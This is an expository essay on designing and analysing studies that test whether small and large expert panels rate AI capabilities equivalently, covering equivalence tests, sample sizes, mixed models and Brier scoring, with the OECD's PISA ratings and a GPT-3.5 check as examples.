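Discussion lowers the ratings by 8 points in the small panels and by 2 points in the large ones. Panel size makes no difference when experts answer alone, but after discussion the small panels' ratings are 6 points lower than the large panels'. An organiser who had compared only small discussing panels with a large survey would have found a gap of 8 points and might have attributed it to panel size. Perhaps one persuasive sceptic can win over five colleagues more easily than 23. In a three-hour meeting, each member of a panel of 6 has half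 an hour to speak, compared with seven and a half minutes in a panel of 24.

The study needs only three groups of people to fill the table's four cells. One group of experts who answer alone can fill both cells in the top row, because a computer can sort their answers into panels of any size afterwards. A panel of 300 can't hold a meeting the way a panel of 6 can, so to include panels that large, the organiser would have to use written exchanges at both sizes.

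A factorial study needs fewer participants if it uses simulated groups, as Bolger and colleagues did. They estimate that comparing two sizes this way takes 120 participants, plus up to about 60 more to supply the responses that the others read, instead of 840 for real groups. In a study of AI capabilities, each expert could read the ratings and reasons of either 5 or 23 others before rating again. But experts couldn't question those reasons or defend their own, so this would be a better test of a written Delphi than of a meeting.

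### One panel is one discussion

A forceful member can pull a whole panel's ratings up or down, and another panel might follow someone else. Having one panel rate 200 questions instead of 20 would measure that panel's judgment more precisely, but it would not show how much ratings vary from one panel to another.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) measured this with a live audience of 5,180 people. Participants answered general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then discussed some of them in groups of five and answered again. After discussion, answers within each group were closer together, but the groups' averages were further apart. Someone who saw only one group would have taken its agreement as a sign of precision.

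Medical researchers have made this mistake too. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) criticised a trial in Thailand that offered a therapy for depression at one hospital and only usual care at another, with 41 patients at each. Any difference between the two groups of patients could have come from the therapy or from the hospitals. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how much hospitals giving the same treatment differ from each other, and they can't learn that from one hospital per treatment, however many patients it has.

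A study with one small discussing panel and one large discussing panel has this flaw. If the large group's members instead answer a survey individually, the organiser can measure the random error on that side, but she still cannot tell how much the small panel's rating depends on its particular discussion. *Methodological Aspects in Randomized Clinical Trials of Nutritional Interventions* suggests a minimum of four groups per condition. That is also a reasonable minimum for discussing panels, although showing equivalence can require more.

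### How many independent experts

An equivalence test checks whether the true difference between two group ratings lies inside the margin. The panels pass if the whole 90% confidence interval around the observed gap does. The test's power is the chance that they will pass, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two equal groups of experts who answer alone, with no true difference between them,

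experts per group = 2 × spread² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ margin²

The 1.645 ensures that panels whose true difference is as large as the margin wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. The 1.282 gives 80% power by allowing a 10% chance of failing in each direction, since random error can make either panel look too high. With a spread of 15 points, these values give the group sizes mentioned earlier, 39 experts for a margin of 10 points and 155 for a margin of 5. With a spread of 35 points, as in the OECD's first numeracy panel, even the 10-point margin would require groups of 210.

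Choosing a sample size by assuming no true difference is risky. If the small panels' true rating were 3 points higher than the large panels', which the ministry would consider harmless, the ministry would need about 57 experts per group for an 80% chance of passing a test with a 10-point margin. For a true difference of 5 points, it would need about 112.

Organisers often can't choose both sizes, because the small panel already exists or because they specifically want to test panels of 12. The power is then

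power = 2 × Φ(margin ÷ standard error of the gap − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. For random panels of 12 and 33, the standard error is 5.06 points, and the power for a margin of 10 points is about 26%. Two panels that truly agree would therefore fail the test about three times out of four. Enlarging the survey from 33 people to 100 raises the power to 41%, and an unlimited number raises it only to 49%, because the small panel's own random error remains.

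*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) explains how to find the size of one group when the other is fixed. The table applies this approach to a margin of 10 points, using the same normal approximation as above.

| Experts in the smaller group | Experts needed in the larger group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 12 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 527 |
| 25 | 85 |
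| 30 | 54 |
| 39 | 39 |

Adding five experts to the smaller group can therefore replace more than 400 in the larger one. If the members answer alone, the smaller group can combine several panels. For example, four random panels of 12 would provide 48 experts.

A ministry that cares only about its standing panel needs fewer outside experts, because the random error of its 12 members no longer counts. It needs 20 outside experts for a margin of 10 points and 78 for a margin of 5.

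### How many discussing panels

Once members talk to each other, their ratings are no longer independent. Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, study medical trials in which some patients receive group therapy and others are treated separately, which is the same structure as several discussing panels compared with a survey. If ratings have the same spread in both, their formula becomes

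variance of the gap = spread² × [(1 + (m − 1) × ρ) ÷ (m × K) + 1 ÷ N]

Here K is the number of panels, m is the number of members in each, and N is the number of people who answer the survey alone. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike ratings are within a panel than between panels. If ρ is 0, discussion has not made the ratings within a panel more alike, and the formula treats the members as independent experts.

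The table shows how many panels of 12 a ministry would need to compare with 60 survey respondents, again for a spread of 15 points, a margin of 10 points and 80% power.

| Correlation within panels (ρ) | How far a discussion typically shifts its panel | Panels of 12 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 points | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3.4 points | 4 |
| 0.10 | 4.7 points | 5 |
| 0.30 | 8.2 points | 11 |

Adding members to each panel is a poor substitute for adding panels, because the variance of the gap cannot fall below ρ × spread² ÷ K. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.30, the ministry would need at least six panels even if each had a thousand members.

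With a correlation of 0.10, a single panel of 12 that held a discussion couldn't pass the test, even if its rating matched the survey's exactly. With unlimited survey respondents, the standard error would still be 6.3 points, and the confidence interval would extend 10.3 points on either side of the observed gap.

Nobody knows the right correlation for panels that rate AI. Candel and van Breukelen say it typically ranges from 0.01 to 0.30 in group treatments. Flight, Allison and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering*, found values below 0.05 in all four trials they reanalysed. The correlation may be higher for expert panels, because experts in a meeting often try to persuade each other, unlike patients who share a therapist. A value of 0.10 seems a sensible starting point, though an organiser who can run two or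 three pilot panels would get a rough estimate of her own.

These calculations also slightly underestimate how many panels are needed when there are few, because the organiser has to estimate from those panels how much discussions vary. Candel and van Breukelen report a rule of thumb, based on trials with at least eight groups, of adding two groups to each side. Our ministry, which assumes a correlation of 0.10, therefore plans for seven panels instead of five. Including 60 survey respondents, it needs 144 experts in total.

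A full factorial study would need more experts. Under the same assumptions, comparing discussion panels of 6 and 24 would take about eight panels of each size, or 240 experts, not counting any panels added for this correction or any experts who answer alone.

### Recruiting and assigning the experts

The organiser first writes down who belongs to the pool, for example anyone who has published AI research or built AI systems for at least two of the last five years. She then recruits everybody in the same way and for the same fee. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, pass on the advice to select experts for their range of knowledge instead of relying on participants to recommend others. A list of conference authors and AI company staff would be a reasonable start.

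Everyone should agree to attend a meeting on a given date before learning whether they have been assigned to a discussion panel or to the survey. Otherwise people who dislike meetings will drop out of the panels but stay in the survey, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

Next, the organiser stratifies the pool by sorting the experts into categories and assigning them at random within each. Suppose the ministry's 144 experts include 24 senior and 24 junior people in each of three subfields (language, vision and reasoning). The computer places two people from each of these six categories in every panel, which leaves ten from each for the survey. Every panel then has the same mix as the survey. Without stratification, about one panel in eight would have at least nine senior or at least nine junior members. Schifano and Niederberger warn that a result can lean towards whichever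 group of experts has the most members, so a difference in the mix could easily be mistaken for an effect of panel size.

If one member of a laboratory joins a panel and a colleague answers the survey, the two may talk, and the panel's arguments can then influence the survey answers. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* recommends assigning whole groups together when participants are likely to share information like this. For a study of AI experts, asking them to keep the questions confidential until everyone has finished is probably enough, unless many of them come from the same few laboratories.

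### Keeping everything else the same

Both groups need the same instructions, example questions, background material and response scale. Schifano and Niederberger cite experiments in which the length of the scale changed the results, and others in which long, abstract statements drew more moderate judgements. Question order can also matter, so each expert should receive the questions in a different random order. This spreads the effects of fatigue across all the questions instead of concentrating them on the same final questions.

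All the experts should also rate the same AI systems within the same two or three weeks. The organiser can name the systems, give their versions and say whether they may search the web or run code. If the panels met in March and the survey ran until June, a new system released in April could raise the survey's ratings even if the instructions named older systems, because respondents would have seen what the new one could do.

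Naming systems creates a new problem, because experts can test them by typing in questions. That may be a good way to find out what AI can do, but then the study no longer compares expert judgement. The organiser should ask everyone not to test the systems during the study, and ask afterwards whether they did.

The discussing panels need the same schedule and script, but preferably not the same facilitator. If one person ran all seven meetings, her influence on every panel would look like an effect of discussion. With several facilitators, differences between them become part of the variation the study measures.

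Everyone should rate the questions twice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* describes a suitable procedure for the panels that discuss. Each expert makes a first estimate with written reasons, the group discusses the main disagreements, and each expert makes a second estimate, with no need for consensus. The first ratings show whether the groups started out alike, and the change between the two ratings shows the effect of discussion. Survey respondents, who answer alone, should rate again after the same interval, because people may change their minds just by thinking about a question twice. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which experts revised less when they could see their previous answers, so the form should show these to everyone or to no one.

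Navajas and colleagues tested whether answers improve when people simply answer a second time. Their groups discussed only four of the eight questions, but participants answered all eight again. On the undiscussed questions, the error of the averaged answers fell by less than 3%, so answering again without discussion helped little. The ministry could run the same check by having each panel discuss a random half of its 60 questions and then answer all 60 again. This would also make the meeting more useful, since three hours allows six minutes for each of 30 questions but only three minutes for each of 60.

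### Questions with checkable answers

If the panels disagree, their ratings won't show which panel is more accurate. The organiser should therefore run the named systems on some of the questions and keep the results secret until the ratings are in. She might test 15 of the ministry's 60 questions, chosen at random so that they are no easier than the rest. AI systems can give different answers to the same question, so she should run each system several times and decide beforehand what counts as success, such as nine correct answers out of ten.

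Published benchmark questions are less suitable than new questions of the same kind, because some experts will already know the scores and the study would partly test who had read the latest paper. However, writing new questions takes time.

Even a few checkable questions can reveal a misunderstanding. If most panelists give the system a 20% chance of correctly answering a question that every named system gets right, they may be imagining a different system from the one in the instructions.

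### Registering the plan

The organiser should publish a dated plan before the first rating arrives. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments (2026)* lists what a Delphi study needs to be reportable: the criterion for being an expert, the panel size, the number of members who leave between rounds, a stopping rule fixed in advance, and the statistic used to judge consensus. For a comparison of panel sizes, the plan should also state the margin, the main quantity and the aggregation rule. It should say that the analysis will account for panel members influencing each other during discussion. For this, Flight and colleagues recommend treating each person who answered alone as a group of one.

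The organiser should set a closing date or a number of completed surveys in advance, and look at the ratings only once it is reached. If she checks the gap between the panels after every ten replies and stops as soon as they pass the equivalence test, she will declare panels equivalent too often.

### Long surveys and dropouts

Sixty questions with written reasons is a lot to ask of busy people, so the organiser can use an incomplete block design, in which each expert rates only some of the questions. If each expert rates 20 of the 60, the overall mean loses little precision. With the variances assumed earlier for an invented field, the spread of experts' averages rises from 14 points to 15, so an equivalence test with a 10-point margin needs 39 independent experts per group instead of 34.

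The loss is much greater for single questions. A panel of 12 would provide only four ratings of each question, and their mean would have a standard error of about 16 points instead of 9.5. Baret and colleagues considered this design for the OECD and noted that it requires a large sample. They also found that they couldn't just send each question to the relevant specialists, because many questions involve both images and language. In a comparison, each question must go to the same share of experts in both groups. Otherwise one group's average might include more of the easy questions.

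A split survey is also awkward for a panel that meets to discuss, because its members would have rated different questions beforehand. It is better to split the survey only when everyone answers alone, or to use a shorter test for everyone.

Some people will leave however short the survey is. *The impact of CPR coach presence and position*, an equivalence study of resuscitation teams, needed at least 33 teams and planned for about 30% more to allow for losses. Unequal losses between panels also reduce precision, and Candel and van Breukelen suggest adding 11% more groups and 11% more separate individuals if group sizes vary moderately. Extra recruits restore the numbers but don't keep the groups comparable. If people from industry leave the discussing panels more often than they leave the survey, the groups will differ in membership as well as method. Collecting everyone's first ratings before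 assigning people to groups also lets the organiser check whether those who left had rated AI differently from those who stayed.

The ministry's plan would cost about EUR 115,000 in fees, at EUR 800 for each of 144 experts. At the OECD's completion rate for experienced experts, the ministry would have to contact about 1,400 people to end up with that many. With less money, it could survey about 80 experts who answer alone. That would be enough to test whether its standing panel is within 5 points of the field, and it could resample the answers to see how much panels of 12 vary. It would have to leave the effect of discussion for a later study.

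## Analysing the ratings and reading the result

Suppose the ministry gets the money for its full study. Seven panels of 12 experts have rated the 60 questions, discussed them and rated them again, while 60 other experts have rated them twice in a survey, without discussion. The ministry now has 8,640 final ratings and wants to know whether the panels and the survey agree to within 10 points.

The analyst should start by plotting one dot per question, with the survey's mean rating on the horizontal axis and the panels' mean on the vertical axis. Dots on the diagonal are questions on which the two groups agree. If nearly all the dots lie a little below it, the panels are slightly less confident in AI in general. If many lie far from it on both sides, the groups disagree on particular questions, but these differences will cancel out in the overall average. A single stray dot may just mean that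 a graph failed to load for some respondents, so the analyst should read the written reasons for that question. But the analyst shouldn't drop a question because it spoils the agreement, unless the registered plan has a rule for doing so.

A second plot should show each expert's average rating, grouped by panel. This would have clearly shown the two camps in the OECD's first numeracy panel.

### Estimating the gap

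The analyst next calculates one average for each expert who answered alone and one for each panel that met. These averages are the units of analysis because each could have been different if the ministry had recruited other people.

Treating each rating as independent makes it too easy to pass an equivalence test. For example, suppose random panels of 12 and 33 experts answer 20 questions alone, with the variances assumed earlier for an invented field. If the true gap were exactly 10 points, a correct test with a 10-point margin would wrongly find the panels equivalent at most 5% of the time. Treating the 900 ratings as independent would raise that error rate to about 21%.

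In the ministry's study, the seven panels have mean ratings of 46, 51, 54, 57, 58, 62 and 64%, which average 56%. The survey respondents average 59%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The gap is therefore −3 points, and

standard error of the gap = √(SD₁² ÷ n₁ + SD₂² ÷ n₂)

Here n₁ is 7, the number of panels, and SD₁ is the standard deviation of their means, about 6.2 points. For the survey, n₂ is 60 and SD₂ is 15. The standard error is therefore 3.1 points. Welch's t-test uses this formula. Lakens recommends the test whenever two groups differ in size, since it doesn't assume they have equal spread.

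The 90% interval is the gap plus or minus t standard errors. With very large groups t is 1.645, but it is higher for small groups because the analyst must estimate the spreads from few observations. Here t is about 1.75, and the interval runs from −8.3 to 2.3 points. If the analyst had treated the 84 panel members as independent, the interval would have been about a fifth narrower. The panels would have passed either way, but if the gap had been slightly larger, this assumption could have changed the result.

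### The two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test consists of two ordinary tests, one for each end of the margin. In the first, the analyst tries to rule out that the panels' true rating is at least 10 points below the survey's. In the second, she tries to rule out that it is at least 10 points above. The two groups are equivalent only if she can rule out both:

(gap + margin) ÷ standard error ≥ t

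(margin − gap) ÷ standard error ≥ t

For the ministry, the first figure is 7 ÷ 3.05, or 2.3, and the second is 13 ÷ 3.05, or 4.3. Both exceed 1.75, so the panels pass. The weaker result is 2.3. If the panels' true rating were 10 points below the survey's, a figure at least this high would occur only about 2% of the time.

Passing both tests is the same as having a 90% interval that lies wholly inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% risk of error and cuts off 5% at one end. The true gap can't be both 10 points too low and 10 points too high, so the overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

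The procedure comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer may need to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same amounts as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compared it with the common practice of the time, in which analysts tested for any difference between the drugs. If they found none, they declared the drugs equivalent as long as the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin.

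This older method can penalise a study for being more precise. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference isn't significant, so the method declares the drugs equivalent. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant, so it doesn't. The two one-sided tests give the opposite, more sensible results, since an estimate of 10 give or take 2 is much better evidence that the true difference is under 20 than an estimate of 10 give or take 6. Schuirmann also found that the older method's risk of wrongly declaring equivalence could reach 6% in a small study and 12% in a large one, although many users believed it was 5%.

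Schuirmann also looked at a rival test that passes more often. Its p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. If those are 0.44 and 0.40, the study can't rule out a large difference in either direction, yet the rival test gives a p-value of 0.04, which would count as equivalence. Schuirmann objected that an inadequate study should have no chance of passing. No study can pass the two one-sided tests if its standard error exceeds the margin divided by the critical value of t.

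With two one-sided tests, many studies of truly equivalent groups fail to show equivalence. *Decisions About Equivalence* calls the procedure "maximally conservative" and recommends Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a true gap inside the margin than one outside it. That is a reasonable alternative, but the analyst must specify how likely gaps of various sizes were before the study, and people who disagree about panel size may also disagree about that. Lakens suggests that researchers can report both results. The two one-sided tests are probably the better main analysis for a public body that has to defend its decision, because they leave less to argue about.

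### The four possible results

The conclusion the organiser can draw depends on where the interval lies relative to zero and to the margin. The example intervals in this table assume a margin of 10 points.

| Result | Example of a 90% interval | What the organiser may say |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | −4 to 6 | Any true difference is too small to matter |
| Different but trivially | 2 to 8 | The panels differ, but by too little to matter |
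| Substantively different | 12 to 24 | The panels differ by enough to matter |
| Inconclusive | −3 to 14, or 3 to 18 | The study can't tell whether the difference matters |

Lakens and the tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* both combine the equivalence test with the usual test against zero, so an interval from 3 to 18 points would count as "different and not equivalent". That is correct, but a hurried reader might conclude that the difference matters, when the true difference could easily be 5 points. It is safer to call a difference substantive only when the whole interval lies beyond the margin.

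If the panels are equivalent, the ministry can choose between them on cost. This result applies only to the quantity and margin it tested, and to similar questions and experts. Lakens recommends stating the margin in any summary that reports equivalence, because "equivalent" means little without it.

Careless ratings can also make the panels look equivalent. Suppose one panel's careful rating would be 70% and the other's 55%, but half of the experts in each panel click at random and average 50%. The group ratings become 60% and 52.5%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 7.5. Lakens points out that confounds can also hide a difference, and that someone who doubts an equivalence result can only settle the matter by repeating the study. Before reporting equivalence, the analyst should at least check that experts gave sensible ratings to a few very easy and very hard questions.

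If the difference is trivial, the ministry can also choose the cheaper panel, but the difference still matters when comparing years. If the ministry has used a survey until now and switches to small panels that rate AI 5 points lower, AI may appear to have stopped improving in the next report. The ministry could run both panels once and adjust the later figures by the gap, or mark a break in the series.

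A substantive difference means the choice of panel would affect decisions. It doesn't show which panel is right, and it shows that size caused the difference only if the design ruled out other causes. The ministry should find out who disagrees with whom before paying for a larger panel.

Small panels often produce inconclusive results, which people often misreport as agreement. Schuirmann states that failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that two drugs differ, and that a further study could still show them to be equivalent. The organiser should publish the interval so that others can combine it with their own results. She also needs a default for inconclusive results, preferably written into the plan, such as keeping the present panel until there is better evidence.

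### A model for individual ratings

Comparing experts' average ratings can mislead when some experts skip questions, because the questions they skip are rarely a random selection. Suppose an expert answers only the 40 easiest questions and gives them an average of 65%. The survey's overall average is 59%, so she looks more generous to AI than the other experts. But if the others gave those same 40 questions an average of 70%, she is 5 points stricter than they are.

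A mixed model corrects for this by estimating the effects of questions, experts and panels together. In words, each rating is the survey's average, plus the gap between formats, plus adjustments for the question, the expert and the panel, plus whatever remains. In symbols,

y = μ + β × D + q + e + D × g + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | One expert's rating of one question |
| μ | Average rating in the survey |
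| β | Gap between the discussing panels and the survey |
| D | 1 for a member of a discussing panel, 0 for a survey respondent |
| q | How far this question is rated above or below the average question |
| e | How generous this expert is compared with others |
| g | How far this panel's ratings are shifted compared with other panels' |
| ε | Everything else, including carelessness and knowledge of this one question |

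Suppose μ is 59 and β is −3. An expert who is 8 points stricter than most sits on a panel that is 2 points more generous than most, and rates a question that is 12 points easier than average. The model predicts a rating of 59 − 3 + 12 − 8 + 2, or 62%. If she gives 68%, ε is 6.

The model is "mixed" because it contains both fixed and random terms. It treats μ and β as fixed numbers because the analyst wants to know their values. The particular panels and experts interest her only as a sample of those the ministry might have recruited, so the model treats e, g and ε as random draws from bell curves centred on zero, and the software estimates the width of each curve. The equivalence test then uses the 90% interval for β as usual.

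Leaving out a random term is the same mistake as counting the wrong units. Without g, the software would treat the 84 panel members as independent, and the standard error would fall from 3.1 points to about 2.5. Without both g and e, it would treat all 8,640 ratings as independent and report a standard error of about 0.7. Many programs also use 1.645 for t by default, which is too small with seven panels, so the analyst should apply a small-sample correction.

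If the ministry cares only about these 60 questions, it can treat q as fixed. If they are a sample from a larger test, q is random, and the gap might have been different on other questions. The analyst should then add a term for how far the gap on each question departs from β, which will widen the interval.

In a study where every expert answers alone, g drops out and D marks whether an expert belongs to the small panel. With complete answers, the model will give almost exactly the same gap as the simple averages. If it doesn't, there is probably an error in the data or the code.

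### When the small panel is part of the large one

The standard error above assumes that nobody belongs to both groups. But a ministry with a survey of 300 experts may want to know whether 12 of them, say the ones it would normally invite, are typical. Those 12 also count towards the survey's mean, so the two averages share some of their random error. If s is the expert spread, n the size of the small panel and N the size of the whole survey, then for a random draw

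variance of the difference = s² × (1/n − 1/N)

The formula has a minus sign because the small panel's n experts are also among the full panel's N. The difference between the small panel's mean and the full panel's mean is (1 − n/N) times the difference between the small panel's mean and the mean of the other N − n experts. Those two groups don't overlap, so the variance of the difference between their means is s² × [1/n + 1/(N − n)]. Multiplying this by (1 − n/N)² gives s² × (1/n − 1/N).

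For a panel of 12 drawn from 300 and a spread of 15 points, this gives the typical difference of 4.2 points mentioned earlier. If the ministry's preferred 12 are 9 points more confident than the survey, they are unusual, because only about 3% of random draws would differ by at least that much in either direction.

The overlap also changes what the margin means. Pooling the OECD's two science panels into one group of 45 gives a mean of 48% on the hard questions. With the same ratings, the core panel's 56% is 8 points above the pooled mean but 11 points above the newcomers' mean. A margin of 10 points against the pooled group would therefore allow a difference of nearly 14 points between the core panel and everyone else. Comparing groups that don't overlap avoids this problem.

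### Single questions

Once the analyst has tested the main quantity, she can look at individual questions to see where the panels disagree. If she tests 60 questions for a difference at the usual 5% level, she should expect about three false alarms even if the panels agree on everything. These false alarms will tend to cluster, because one unusually strict panel can cause several at once.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the p-value for each of the 60 questions has to fall below about 0.08%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it will miss many real differences. If the aim is only to list questions for experts to discuss, a looser rule that allows perhaps a tenth of them to be false alarms makes more sense.

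Equivalence tests also need correction when an analyst runs many of them. If she tests 60 questions and reports the ones that pass, some will have passed by luck. She needs no correction if she claims equivalence only when all 60 pass, just as the two one-sided tests need none because both must pass. But hardly any study could meet that standard. Even ignoring the effects of discussion, the ministry's interval for a typical question would extend about 9 points on each side, so a question would pass only if its gap were under 1 point.

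It is more informative to estimate how much the true gap between the panels varies from question to question. Suppose the members of a 12-person panel and a 33-person panel answer alone, and the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 14 points across questions. With the variances assumed earlier, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10. The true gaps then have a standard deviation of √(14² − 10²), or about 10 points, so roughly half of the variance is real disagreement about particular questions. If the observed standard deviation were 10 or 11, there would be little point in discussing why the panels differ on any one question.

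### Other aggregation rules and coarse scales

The analyst should then repeat the comparison with the median and the majority vote. Neither has a simple standard error, so she can use the bootstrap. The computer redraws each group at random from its own members, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 90% of the gaps is the interval. Each draw must take an expert with all their ratings, or a whole panel if the panel's members conferred. With only a few panels, the interval will still tend to be too narrow.

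If the means pass and the medians fail, a few extreme experts or a split panel may be responsible, and the plot of expert averages should show which. The analyst can't try three rules and report only the one that gives the answer she wanted. The registered rule determines the conclusion, and the results under the other rules show how much that conclusion depends on the choice of rule.

The OECD left out questions on which its experts reached no majority, which can also distort comparisons between panels. Suppose two panels both say that AI can answer 12 of 20 questions. The first says no to the other eight, so it gives AI a score of 60%. The second says no to three and is tied on five, so it gives AI 12 out of 15, or 80%. The analyst should compare the panels only on questions where both reached a majority, and report how many each left undecided.

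Coarse scales distort an overall mean less than they distort any other result. On the OECD's five-step scale, a rating can be up to 12.5 points from what the expert thinks. If these errors are unrelated, they shift a mean of 240 ratings by only about half a point. On a single question, however, the errors may all be in the same direction. If 12 experts hold views between 55 and 62%, they will all choose 50%, and adding more experts would not correct the error.

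When one panel has used the five steps and the other a continuous scale, the analyst can round the continuous ratings to the nearest step and repeat the comparison. To count votes, she also needs a rule for ratings near 50%. On its adult skills test, the OECD counted 75 and 100% as yes and 0 and 25% as no, and omitted "Maybe" (50%). A newcomer's rating of 60% counts as a yes if the cutoff is 50%, but if it is first rounded to the nearest step, it becomes "Maybe" and is omitted. The OECD put the majority-vote results for science in an online annex, and anyone who uses them to compare the two panels should check how it treated such ratings.

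### The OECD figures re-analysed

The spread among the OECD's experts gives a rough margin of error for its science results. With a spread of 15 points, the gap between the two panels has a standard error of 5.1 points and the critical t value is 1.68, so each 90% interval extends 8.5 points either side of the gap. The table also shows results for spreads of 14.5 and 17.3 points, the lowest and highest that the OECD reported. Gaps are positive because the core panel was more confident.

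| Questions | Gap | 90% interval, spread 15 | Spread 14.5 | Spread 17.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 points | −3.5 to 13.5 | −3.2 to 13.2 | −4.8 to 14.8 |
| Medium | 9 points | 0.5 to 17.5 | 0.8 to 17.2 | −0.8 to 18.8 |
| Hard | 11 points | 2.5 to 19.5 | 2.8 to 19.2 | 1.2 to 20.8 |

All three results are inconclusive, because none of these intervals shows either equivalence within 10 points or a difference of more than 10 points. The 10-point margin is only an illustration, and readers can apply their own. With a spread of 15, the results would show equivalence for any margin above 13.5 points on the easy questions, 17.5 on the medium ones and 19.5 on the hard ones. A study of this size could have shown equivalence within 10 points only if the observed gap had been less than 1.5 points.

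The hard questions come closest to showing a real difference between the panels. Even a 95% interval for the gap, from 0.8 to 21.2 points, excludes zero. But this is the largest of three gaps, and the interval includes zero if we correct for three tests or use the larger spread.

These calculations depend on some rough assumptions. The published spread is for experts' averages over a whole assessment. An average over only the easy or only the hard questions uses fewer answers, so it should vary more. If the 20 questions were divided about evenly between the three difficulty levels, the variances assumed earlier would give a spread of about 17.6 points, and each interval would extend 10 points either way. The ratings for the three levels are also not independent, because the same people gave all of them.

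The spread fits the overall gap better. That gap must lie between 5 and 11 points, however many questions each level contained, so its interval reaches at least 13.5. This is probably the most reliable figure in the re-analysis, but it too is inconclusive.

If an organisation will keep consulting the same 12 people, only the newcomers' random error counts, and the intervals shrink to 4.4 points either way. The interval for easy questions then runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points, just inside a 10-point margin, though with a spread of 17.3 it extends just past that margin. The intervals for medium and hard questions still reach 13.4 and 15.4 points. So even then, the OECD could say only that its own panel was close to the newcomers on easy questions.

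No interval can correct for differences between the panels other than size. The OECD has the individual ratings, so it could add a term for seniority to a mixed model and estimate how much of the gap the graduate students account for. The result is unlikely to be clear, because with a spread of 15 points, a comparison of the 12 core experts with the 18 experienced newcomers would have an interval of 9.5 points either way.

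## Whether a larger panel is more accurate

Even if the OECD had shown that its two panels agreed, it would not have known whether either was right. To find out, somebody has to test AI on the questions or wait for events to settle them.

### Scoring ratings against results

The usual measure of accuracy for ratings like these is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (rating − result)²

Here a rating of 80% counts as 0.8, and the result is 1 if AI succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A panel that is always certain and right scores 0, one that rates everything at 50% scores 0.25, and one that is always certain and wrong scores 1. This invented example has two questions.

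| Question | Small panel | Large panel | AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | Right |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | Wrong |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.065 | |

The small panel's score is (0.2² + 0.4²) ÷ 2 = 0.10, and the large panel's is (0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 = 0.065. The large panel's lower score is better, because it was more doubtful that AI would correctly answer the question it got wrong. If AI had answered both questions correctly, the small panel would have done much better, scoring 0.20 to the large panel's 0.365.

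A reliable comparison takes many more questions than the 15 our ministry planned to test. Suppose AI can solve half the questions of some type, and one panel rates them all at 50% while the other rates them all at 60%. With 15 questions, the overconfident panel would get the better score 30% of the time. The ministry would need nearly 800 questions for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the panels' scores.

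We can also use the Brier score to work out how much accuracy a larger panel adds. For random panels whose members answer alone, and whose ratings the organiser averages,

average score of the panels = score of the field's mean + standard error²

With the variances assumed earlier for a hypothetical field, the standard error on a single question is 9.5 points for a panel of 12 experts and 5.7 points for a panel of 33. Lower scores are better, and this error adds 0.009 to the smaller panel's score and 0.003 to the larger panel's, so the 21 extra experts improve the score by only 0.006. If the whole field's ratings are 20 points too high, that adds 0.04 to the score of a panel of any size.

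### The OECD's check against GPT-3.5

In 2023, the OECD tested its experts' ratings by commissioning researchers to try GPT-3.5 on PISA questions, including 16 of the 20 science questions that the experts had rated. GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022, before the experts gave their ratings. It solved 12 of the 16 questions, including all the easy ones. The results below treat a mean rating above 50% as a judgment that AI can solve the question.

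| Experts' mean rating | GPT-3.5 solved it | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 2 |

The experts were right on 13 questions, but someone who knew nothing about AI and called every question solvable would have been right on 12. The experts gave low ratings to only three questions, and a random choice of three would have included at least two of GPT-3.5's failures 14% of the time. The OECD concluded that experts can correctly assess the state of the art, but one extra correct answer is weak evidence for that.

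The experts' three misses were all close to 50%. They gave 47% to a question that GPT-3.5 solved, and 55% and 62% to two that it failed. A Brier score would penalise these misses less than confident ones, and the OECD could calculate it from the 16 mean ratings it published in a chart. Rating every question at 75%, GPT-3.5's actual success rate, would give a score of 0.19, which is a useful benchmark.

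But the experts were rating an imagined system adapted to the test, for example by training it on similar questions, and GPT-3.5 had no such help. An adapted system could presumably solve any question that GPT-3.5 solved, and it might also have solved some that GPT-3.5 failed. The ratings of 55 and 62% may therefore not have been mistakes, and the two low ratings that GPT-3.5 seemed to confirm may have been too low. If an adapted system could have solved all 16 questions, the experts would still have been right on 13, but someone who called every question solvable would have been right on all 16.

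The researchers also tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It would have been a useful second check because it is closer to what a well-funded team could have built within a year of the ratings.

The check doesn't show which panel was more accurate, because the OECD did not score the two separately. Its chart doesn't specify whose ratings it averages. The OECD later cites the match with GPT-3.5 as evidence for the larger group's ratings, which suggests that the chart shows the 33 newcomers' ratings, but this isn't certain. GPT-3.5 solved every easy question it tried, so the core panel's published average of 78% on those questions was closer to the result than the newcomers' 73%, but this is only a small hint that the core panel was more accurate.

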